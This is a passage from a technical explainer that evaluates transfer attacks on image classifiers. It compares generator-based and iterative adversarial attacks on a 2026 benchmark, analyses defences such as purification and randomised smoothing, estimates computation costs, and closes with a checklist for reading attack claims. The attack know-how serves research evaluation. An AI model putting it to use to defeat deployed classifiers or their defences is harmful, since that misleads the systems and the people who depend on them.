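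Part of a universal generator's success may come from producing banded, high-contrast textures, which disturb many classifiers even without optimisation. To measure what training adds, a test should include procedural noise, which is produced by a formula, with the same perturbation budget. Fooling a classifier on 60% of images is impressive if random noise reaches 10%, but much less so if procedural noise reaches 50%.

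### The 2026 benchmark

For image-dependent attacks, the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues removes many of these differences. It uses the same 1,000 images for every attack, an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. It tests the attacks on four convolutional networks, four transformers or transformer hybrids, and five defences. Untargeted iterative attacks take ten steps of 1.6 levels. An attack succeeds if the model predicts any label other than the true one, so the results are error rates.

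The published average covers all 13 victim models, including the surrogate. The table below also shows the seven other standard classifiers separately from the defences. CDA is the generator by Naseer and colleagues, and DSVA is the one by Wu and colleagues.

| Attack | Type | All 13 | Seven other classifiers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Iterative, transformed inputs | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
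| DRA | Iterative, retrained surrogate | 86.4% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| MEF | Iterative, improved gradients | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 87.5% | 52.7% |
| BFA | Iterative, feature loss | 71.6% | 80.7% | 52.3% |
| CDA | Generator | 69.6% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| DSVA | Generator | 58.5% | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| Momentum FGSM | Iterative | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |

LTP leads momentum FGSM by 37 points and trails OPS by 16. A paper that compares its generator only with the FGSM family can therefore report a large improvement and still be far from the strongest attack. The same problem affects papers on iterative attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that several newer methods do worse than variance tuning, an older refinement of momentum FGSM that averages 52.7%.

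Including the surrogate among the victims inflates every attack's average success rate, especially for weak attacks. Momentum FGSM succeeds on 99.9% of images against the surrogate, ResNet-50, but averages only 33.1% over the other 12 victims. Excluding ResNet-50 lowers LTP's average only from 75.1% to 73.0%, so its lead over Momentum FGSM grows from 37 to 40 points.

The generators may not all have used the same surrogate. DSVA uses DINO and MAE by design, so ResNet-50 would be an unseen victim for it. ADA and GE-ADVGAN succeeded on about 70% of images against ResNet-50 but about 90% against VGG-16. This suggests that, as with the targeted generators TTP and M3D, their gradients did not come from the tested ResNet-50, which may partly explain their low averages.

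Generators also draw on much more data. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP on up to 1.2 million photographs, while an ordinary iterative attack uses only the image it is attacking. The comparison is fair for an attacker who already has a trained generator. It does not show that a generator makes better use of the same computation, and ten steps are few for an iterative attack. DRA is a closer match because it also needs training in advance, to fine-tune the surrogate so that its gradients reflect the data distribution. DRA beats LTP by 11 points overall, almost entirely because it does better against the defences.

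On the seven standard classifiers, LTP is slightly ahead of MEF. LTP scores lowest on two of the transformers, ViT (53.5%) and PiT (69.7%), and exceeds 94% on the other five classifiers.

### Defended classifiers

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. The other defences in the benchmark leave the classifier's job the same but change what it receives:

- **HGD and NRP** pass the image through a network that removes perturbations. NRP's network learns to bring the perceptual features of a perturbed image back to those of the clean one.
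- **DiffPure** adds Gaussian noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.
- **Randomised smoothing (RS)** classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label.

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

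σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this length is 0.64 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation that changes every value by 16 levels has a length of about 24, so such a guarantee does not cover the attacks in the benchmark. Smoothing may still stop them in practice.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
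|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step FGSM | 40.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| DSVA | 42.5% | 72.7% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

LTP scored 41.1% against the adversarially trained classifier, succeeding on only 11 more images out of 1,000 than a single FGSM step did. The classifier would probably misclassify most of the images counted in that score without any attack. The generator ADA scored 38.4%, and dozens of unrelated attacks scored between 39% and 43%. An attack rarely corrects more of a classifier's mistakes than it causes, so the error rate on clean images is probably close to 38%, and LTP adds about 3 points. The same reasoning applies to randomised smoothing, where the weakest attacks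 score about 26%.

LTP averages 52.7% against the defences, but it succeeds almost every time against HGD and almost never against two others. NRP is more effective against DSVA than against any other attack in the benchmark, but DiffPure is less effective against DSVA than against LTP or CDA. Even the adversarially trained classifier is vulnerable to transfer, as the OPS and DRA results show.

Purification also narrows the differences between universal attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested SPGD, SGA and DM-UAP with a budget of 10. Average fooling rates ranged from 67.7% to 80.1% against JPEG compression, from 49.4% to 50.9% against the purifier NRP, and from 37.8% to 39.7% against the purifier DiffPure. Some of the remaining label changes may come from the purifier, because it also alters clean images. Running the purifier on clean images would show how many.

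All these attacks ignore the defence while building their perturbations, so a low success rate says little about an attacker who knows about it. The 20 rounds of retraining by Hayes and Danezis are a clear example. In each round, they retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier with the loss

a · L(x, y) + (1 − a) · L(x + δ, y),

which mixes clean images with images carrying the UAN's patterns. A test with the old patterns alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect, but each new UAN fooled the retrained classifier again.

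### Training against a changing classifier

Bose and colleagues turned this back-and-forth into a training method. In their Adversarial Example Games (AEG), the generator g and a classifier f train at the same time, with opposite aims:

max over g of min over f of E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ] + λ · E[ L(f(x), y) ].

Here z is the random category inside the generator. The first term is the classifier's loss on perturbed images, which the generator is trained to raise and the classifier to lower. The second term, weighted by λ, is the classifier's loss on clean images. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks required a λ above zero, because real target classifiers are good at classifying clean images and the generator should be trained against classifiers like them.

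The classifier in the game, unlike a frozen surrogate, can correct a quirk of its weights as soon as the generator exploits it, so the generator can rely only on weaknesses that retraining cannot remove. Bose and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At this equilibrium, the generator produces the perturbed data set on which the best classifier of the given type has the highest possible loss.

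For a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1, the solution can have a simple form. If none of the equilibrium weights w* is zero, the best generator outputs

x − y · ε · sign(w*).

This attack is an FGSM step against the most robust linear classifier instead of an ordinary one. It shifts all images of one class in the same direction, towards the other class. The general proof requires the set of classifiers to be convex, meaning that the average of any two classifiers in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex set, so the theory is only a guide for them.

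The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8 levels for CIFAR-10. With VGG-16 as the source architecture, AEG caused an average error rate of 92.5% over five architectures, compared with 62.7% for the best iterative attack. With ResNet-18 as the source, the rates were 90.5% and 82.9%.

Bose and colleagues also report error rates on clean images, which makes their results for defended CIFAR-10 classifiers easy to interpret. The first four classifiers trained on perturbations made with other networks, and the last trained on PGD perturbations of its own.

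| Defended classifier | Clean images | Best iterative attack | AEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.5% | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 14.8% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| PGD-trained classifier | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

On the PGD-trained classifier, AEG raised the error rate 8.7 percentage points above the clean rate, twice the increase from the best iterative attack. That is a clear improvement, but the classifier still labelled 78% of the images correctly.

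These experiments compare AEG with iterative attacks, so they do not measure how much the game itself contributes. Measuring that would require training the same generator against a frozen classifier. Bose and colleagues describe scaling to larger data sets such as ImageNet as a major challenge, because training two competing networks is hard to stabilise.

### When a generator pays for itself

The simplest way to compare how much computation the attacks need is to count gradient computations through the classifier. Training a generator for one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs takes 1.2 million of them. An iterative attack takes one per step for each image, so it reaches the same total after 120,000 images at 10 steps or 12,000 at 100 steps.

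This count leaves out the generator's arithmetic. A typical ResNet generator takes about 16.5 billion multiplications per forward pass, and training takes roughly three times as many, or 49.5 billion. ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion per pass, so computing a gradient with frozen weights takes 8 billion. Each training image therefore takes about 57.5 billion multiplications, not much less than the 80 billion for attacking an image in 10 steps. VGG-16 takes about 15.5 billion per pass, so attacking it iteratively takes more computation.

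| Steps per image | Gradient computations only | All arithmetic, ResNet-50 | All arithmetic, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120,000 images | 1.1 million images | 330,000 images |
| 100 | 12,000 images | 88,000 images | 31,000 images |

On this estimate, a 10-step iterative attack is the better choice for perturbing the 50,000 ImageNet validation images once. At 100 steps, the better choice depends on the classifier. The generator compares more favourably with attacks that compute gradients for 10 or 20 altered copies of the image at every step, since 10 steps with 10 copies take as much computation as 100 ordinary steps. Below the break-even point, a generator can still be justified if perturbations are needed quickly or access to the classifier is limited.

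For universal patterns, the break-even point comes much sooner. Against VGG-16, SGA makes 20 passes over 10,000 images and uses each image four times per pass, for a total of 800,000 gradient computations per pattern. NAG needs 600,000 to 700,000 training images and perturbs each one twice because of its diversity term, so it takes 1.2 to 1.4 million gradient computations. Running NAG's small network adds little to this. Training NAG therefore takes less computation than making two SGA patterns, and the trained network can then produce any number of patterns, though each will probably be weaker on the surrogate than one from SGA.

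### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Look up the victim's error rate on clean images. If the paper counts success against the true label, only the increase over that rate is due to the attack.
2. Convert the budget to levels out of 255, and check that it is a hard limit and not a penalty.
3. Check the exact classifier, including its version and weights, especially for results copied from another paper.
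4. Recompute the average without the surrogate, and look at defended classifiers separately.
5. Note how many images the test used. With 1,000, a lead of one or two points may be chance.
6. Find out how many patterns or attempts stand behind each figure, and whether it is an average or the best result.
7. Look for strong competitors with the same budget: SGA or DM-UAP and procedural noise for universal patterns, and OPS or MEF for image-dependent ones.
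8. Compare the results for older methods with the figures in their original papers. A large drop suggests a faulty re-run.
9. For a defence, ask for its results on clean images and against a generator trained on the defended classifier.
10. Add the training cost to any claim about speed, and divide it by the number of images the attacker actually needs to perturb.
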